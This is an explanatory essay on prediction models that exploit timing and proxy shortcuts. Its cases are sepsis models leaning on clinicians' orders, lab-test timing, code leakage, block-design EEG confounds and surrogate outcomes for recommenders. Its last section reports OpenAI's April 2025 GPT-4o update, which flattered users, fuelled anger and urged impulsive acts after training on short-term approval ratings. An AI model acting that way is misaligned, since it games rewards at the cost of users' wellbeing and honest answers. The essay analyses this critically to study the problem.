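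Sometimes a clinician's order is part of the label. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, used the common Sepsis-3 criteria, which require a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected only if the record contained both a culture and antibiotics.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis, and that doctors order an early blood culture for 40 of these 50 and for 95 of the other 950. Sepsis will then develop in about 30 per cent of the patients with an order and about 1 per cent of the rest. Researchers usually score models that predict sepsis by AUROC, the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher risk score than a random patient without it, with ties counting as half. A model that uses only the presence of an order scores 0.85, compared with 0.5 for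 guessing, even though it uses no measurements of the patient's body. Before doctors have ordered any cultures, the model gives all 1,000 patients the same risk and scores 0.5.

This shortcut works during the delay between a doctor's suspicion and the label. If a diagnosis entered the record as soon as a doctor suspected it, no training example would contain the order before the diagnosis was recorded. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that updates its score every 20 minutes would make 21 predictions in that time. The survey did not test what models learn from this delay.

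### What the hour of a blood test reveals

Doctors' worries also affect when patients have tests. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. They used each of 272 kinds of laboratory test to predict whether a patient would be alive three years later. For 233 of them, simply having the test ordered was significantly associated with survival, even after adjusting for age, sex and race.

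They then compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted survival, where timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the time since the last test of the same kind. For 174 kinds of test, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174, or 68 per cent. The effect was large for white blood cell counts.

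| When the patient had the test | Result | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. | Normal | 85.4% |
| 4 p.m. | Abnormally low | 93.0% |
| 4 p.m. | Abnormally high | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the last one | Normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the last one | Abnormally low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the last one | Abnormally high | 95.3% |

The hour of a blood test is linked to survival but does not itself harm patients. Doctors rarely order a blood count in the middle of the night, or a second one within a day, unless they think the patient is seriously ill. Whether the patient was staying in hospital explained only part of the link between hour and survival. Part of it may also be biological, since some blood measurements follow a daily rhythm.

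Delay cannot explain why the timing of a test predicted the outcome better than its result did, because the order and the result both come about three years before the outcome. When Agniel and colleagues predicted readmission within 30 days instead, timing did better for 56 of 70 kinds of test, or 80 per cent. Timing's advantage was therefore no smaller at a much shorter delay, but readmission and death are such different outcomes that the comparison is weak evidence either way.

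The study measured how well each feature predicts, not how much a model with access to both would rely on it. For 127 of the 210 kinds of test that patients had taken at least twice, the best model used both the timing and the result.

### Sepsis alerts before and after treatment begins

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring reliance. It examined the original Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial system that many US hospitals use, in 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Patients developed sepsis in 3,766 of these stays, and in 85 per cent of those cases clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

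The model's AUROC was 0.87 when all predictions up to discharge were included. It fell to 0.62 with only the predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47 with only those made before the clinicians' first order. Across the same three sets of predictions, the share of sepsis cases that reached the hospital's alert threshold fell from 79 to 38 to 20 per cent. By this measure, the model gave no useful warning before clinicians acted.

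The Epic model includes antibiotics among its inputs, so it may have relied on the clinicians' actions. But with an earlier cut-off, the model also has less information about the patient, and the illness is at an earlier stage. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simpler model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09 compares with 0.15 for the Epic model, so only the remaining 0.06 is evidence of reliance on orders. Kamran and colleagues concluded that both reliance and missing data probably contributed.

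The scoring method may also account for part of the fall. It used the highest score from each stay before the cut-off, and a longer stay has more chances to produce a high score. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours. At one score every 20 minutes, that gives 15 scores for a patient with sepsis and 258 for a patient without it, if scoring continued until discharge for the second group. If all the scores were independent random numbers, the patient with sepsis would have the higher maximum only 5 per cent of the time. Real scores change much more slowly, so the bias would be far smaller, but it could help to explain an AUROC below 0.5.

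A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published evidence of the model's benefits for patients. An alert could help even if a doctor has already made the diagnosis, for example by speeding up the next step in treatment.

### The updated model

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals train further on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, including the University of Michigan. They moved the cut-off to the clinicians' first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that can reveal poor circulation). In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group.

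| Model and place | AUROC before the patient met the criteria | AUROC before the clinicians' first order |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, Michigan | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Simpler model without orders, Michigan | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Updated model, Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Updated model, three other health systems | 0.85 to 0.92 | 0.82 to 0.90 |
| Updated model, Mass General Brigham | 0.89 | 0.75 (lactate orders only) |

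In the study by Wong and colleagues, the updated model hardly depended on predictions made after clinicians had acted. It is unclear which change was responsible, because the new version uses a different type of model as well as local training, and the studies of the two versions defined sepsis differently. The updated model still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

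The updated model was also sending alerts to clinicians during the study. If an alert led a doctor to order a lactate test, the order would count as the doctor recognizing sepsis, and the model would appear to have recognized it first. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, they found that performance did not drop when they cut off predictions at the first culture or antibiotic order, but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they cut them off at the first lactate order.

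That fall is hard to interpret because another measure of accuracy, the area under the precision-recall curve, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This measure depends on how common sepsis is in the group, so the rise suggests that the cut-off changed which patients were compared. The model also scored 0.75 without the cut-off among patients admitted through the emergency department. Comparing sick patients with other sick patients, instead of with people who soon went home, could therefore lower the score as much as the lactate cut-off did.

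*Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* found a smaller loss in models that recommend treatments, with AUROC usually falling by less than 0.05 among patients who had not yet received the treatment in question. These patients may have been harder to diagnose, though traces of treatment in the other patients' records probably helped the models.

### Valid times and misleading information

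Checking the time on every entry removes only part of the problem. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) distinguish between information from the future and information that depends on a clinician's judgement. A model that uses a lactate order an hour after a doctor placed it is not using future information. But it may still fail in a hospital with too few staff to notice the patient and order the test, which is where a warning would be most useful.

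Errors are more striking when models learn from information recorded after the outcome. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to predict death in hospital from diagnostic codes alone, which staff finalise after the patient has left or died. The models reached an AUROC of about 0.97 in a public database of hospital records, partly by using codes for brain death and palliative care. One model also relied heavily on a code for a scratched cornea, perhaps because staff record minor injuries when a patient has no more serious problems.

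Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 highly cited studies that built prediction models from the same family of databases. Of the 92 that predicted an event during a hospital stay, 37 used that stay's diagnostic codes as inputs, although the databases' documentation warns against it. They did not measure how much those models relied on the codes.

Notes written during a stay are harder to clean. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) points out that discharge plans can appear in doctors' notes before the discharge. Removing the word "discharge" would leave indirect signs of those plans.

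Yang and colleagues also warn that the drop in a score when the cut-off is moved earlier does not measure how much the clinicians' judgement contributed, because the move also changes which patients are included, the time left before the outcome and the share who fall ill. They propose comparing a model with reviewers who see only what the record contained at a given moment. For example, reviewers might judge whether a patient was recovering normally at 6 a.m. on the third day after an operation, without knowing what happened next. The proposal has no results yet.

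To test whether the delay itself matters, researchers could train copies of one model on the same records with the label placed at different times, such as at the first sign of suspicion, when the patient met the criteria, and several hours later. Each copy would then score the same patients twice, with and without a culture order in the record. If later labels made the model rely more on the order, its presence would change the score more in the copies trained with later labels.

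### Forty classes in forty blocks

The order in which researchers collect data can create a temporal confounder. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Spampinato and colleagues recorded EEGs from six people as they looked at 2,000 photographs, 50 from each of 40 classes of object. They reported that a network could identify the class from less than half a second of EEG with 82.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 2.5 per cent for random guessing.

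Each person saw all 50 photographs of a class in a row, at half a second each, with a 10-second pause before the next class. EEG signals drift over minutes for reasons unrelated to the photographs, and every test example came from the same 50-photograph block as many training examples. Because of the pauses, knowing the recording time to within 5 seconds would be enough to identify the class every time, without any information about the picture.

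In *Training on the test set?*, Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) repeated the recordings with one new participant, once with the classes in blocks and once with them shuffled. They also tried several kinds of classifier on the original data.

| Classifier | Original data, blocks | New data, blocks | New data, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 93.7% | 63.1% | 0.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 42.9% | 100.0% | 1.4% |
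| Support vector machine | 94.0% | 100.0% | 2.7% |
| Small feedforward network | 49.0% | 21.9% | 1.5% |
| Convolutional network | 97.4% | 85.9% | 2.1% |

On the original data, the recurrent network still reached 92.9 per cent accuracy when it received only one millisecond of signal from a random moment within each half second. The brain's response to a picture unfolds over time, so a classifier that used that response should have been less accurate with so little signal.

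In their most revealing test, the researchers kept the shuffled recordings but gave every example in a block the same arbitrary label. This separated the content of the pictures from the block, two features that had always gone together. The labels were unrelated to the pictures, so a classifier could succeed only by recognising the block. Accuracy rose from chance to nearly 100 per cent.

Slow drift was a large part of the explanation, but not all. When Li and colleagues removed frequencies below 14 cycles a second from the original data, the original network's accuracy fell from about 93 to 32 per cent. With a similar filter on their own block recordings, the support vector machine's accuracy fell from 100 to 4.5 per cent, but the convolutional network still scored 60.5 per cent. The convolutional network scored 2.1 per cent on the shuffled recordings with the same filter, so the faster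 signals also seem to have carried information about the block.

*Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), a reply to critics, defends the use of blocks. It argues that temporal correlations in EEG data last for seconds, not minutes, and that rapid shuffling suppresses the brain signals a classifier needs. Its own version of the test with arbitrary block labels raised accuracy by less than 10 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent in the critics' work.

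If shuffling suppresses useful signals, chance accuracy on shuffled pictures cannot prove that the block recordings contained no information about the pictures. But the test with arbitrary labels does not depend on whether shuffling suppresses signals, and both sides found at least some inflation of accuracy. They disagree about its size, which may vary with the equipment, the participant and the filtering. *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020), a follow-up by the critics, reports chance accuracy in six attempts to repeat the original experiment with shuffled classes and nine kinds of classifier.

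Every example had its correct label from the start, so none of this involved late feedback. The classes and the signal both changed slowly, so elapsed time was a good proxy for the class. The brake light is a good proxy for a similar reason, and that case doesn't require a long wait for the label either.

### Clicks now, satisfaction later

A company that recommends films or podcasts wants its customers to be satisfied months later, but it has to choose the next recommendation immediately. Clicks arrive within seconds and in large numbers. Whether a customer stays for months also depends on the price, the competition and thousands of other recommendations, so the effect of any one recommendation is hard to detect.

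Suppose a better recommendation raises the chance of a click from 10 to 11 per cent, and the chance that the customer is still subscribed after six months from 80 to 80.1 per cent. A test would need about 170 times as many customers to detect the second change as the first, and it would take six months. A company therefore has good reason to train on clicks even if it knows they are only a proxy for retention.

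The surrogate index is a statistical compromise that Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed in 2019. It combines several early measurements into a forecast of the late outcome, and it has three steps:

1. In old records that contain both, estimate how the late outcome Y depends on the early measurements S and on background facts X, such as the customer's age.
2. In a new experiment, use that relationship to forecast Y for every customer as soon as S is available.
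3. Subtract the average forecast in the control group from the average forecast in the treated group.

In symbols, the forecast and the estimated effect are

h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X], from the old records

effect = average of h among treated customers − average of h among control customers

The key assumption, surrogacy, is that once S and X are known, the treatment gives no further information about Y, so the early measurements must capture every route by which the treatment affects the late outcome. The relationship in the old records must also hold in the new experiment.

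Suppose old records show that listeners who finish one more episode a week are 2 percentage points more likely to be subscribed a year later. A new design automatically starts the next episode, which raises the number of finished episodes by 1.5 a week, so the index forecasts a gain of 3 points. If the automatic start also annoys people enough to lower subscriptions directly by 5 points, the true effect is a loss of 2 points. Adding a measure of annoyance, such as how often people press "stop", might repair the forecast.

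The old relationship could also overstate the effect of finishing episodes. Keen listeners finish more episodes and stay longer, so part of the 2-point difference may come from their keenness. If so, getting less keen people to finish more episodes would bring a smaller gain than the index forecasts.

Surrogacy resembles the first assumption of Chen and colleagues' screening theorem, which allows a model to ignore the cause. Surrogacy similarly allows the surrogate index to ignore how the early measurements changed. Surrogacy is safest to assume when an analyst uses the index to assess a few changes chosen for other reasons. A recommender trained to maximise the index would instead search through many possible changes and favour any that raised the early measurements without improving the late outcome.

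Researchers at Netflix tested the method in 2023 on 200 of the company's past experiments. They compared forecasts from the first 14 days with the effects measured after 63 days, and the two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time. Such agreement is easier to reach if many of the changes had no detectable effect at either time. The surrogates were also early values of the same measure being forecast, so the test only weakly supports using clicks to forecast satisfaction a year later. The test did not compare recommenders trained on early signals with recommenders trained on late ones.

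### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

Ratings from a chatbot's users are another fast signal. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

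OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was partly about timing. It says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

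The two accounts are compatible but suggest different remedies. If the ratings came too early, later ones would help. If they had too much weight compared with the other rewards, later ratings would reduce flattery only if people had come to regret it by then, and a person who enjoys praise may still approve of it a month later.

Fast signals also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and it did well on standard tests. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-release tests specifically measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

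By 27 April, two days after OpenAI finished releasing the update, early usage, internal signals and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. Because the problem showed up so quickly, a test for flattery might have caught it before release, without waiting months to see how people's lives turned out.

OpenAI's two accounts don't include measurements of how much more the model flattered people, or results from versions trained without the new reward. The hindsight-rating experiments make it plausible that early ratings did harm, but they did not isolate timing either. OpenAI could test its explanation by asking the same users to rate the same conversations again after a month. It could then train two copies of the model that differed only in which set of ratings they used, giving each set the same weight, and a third copy with no user ratings. If the first two copies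 flattered people equally and the third did so much less, the cause would be rewarding user approval, regardless of when the ratings were collected.
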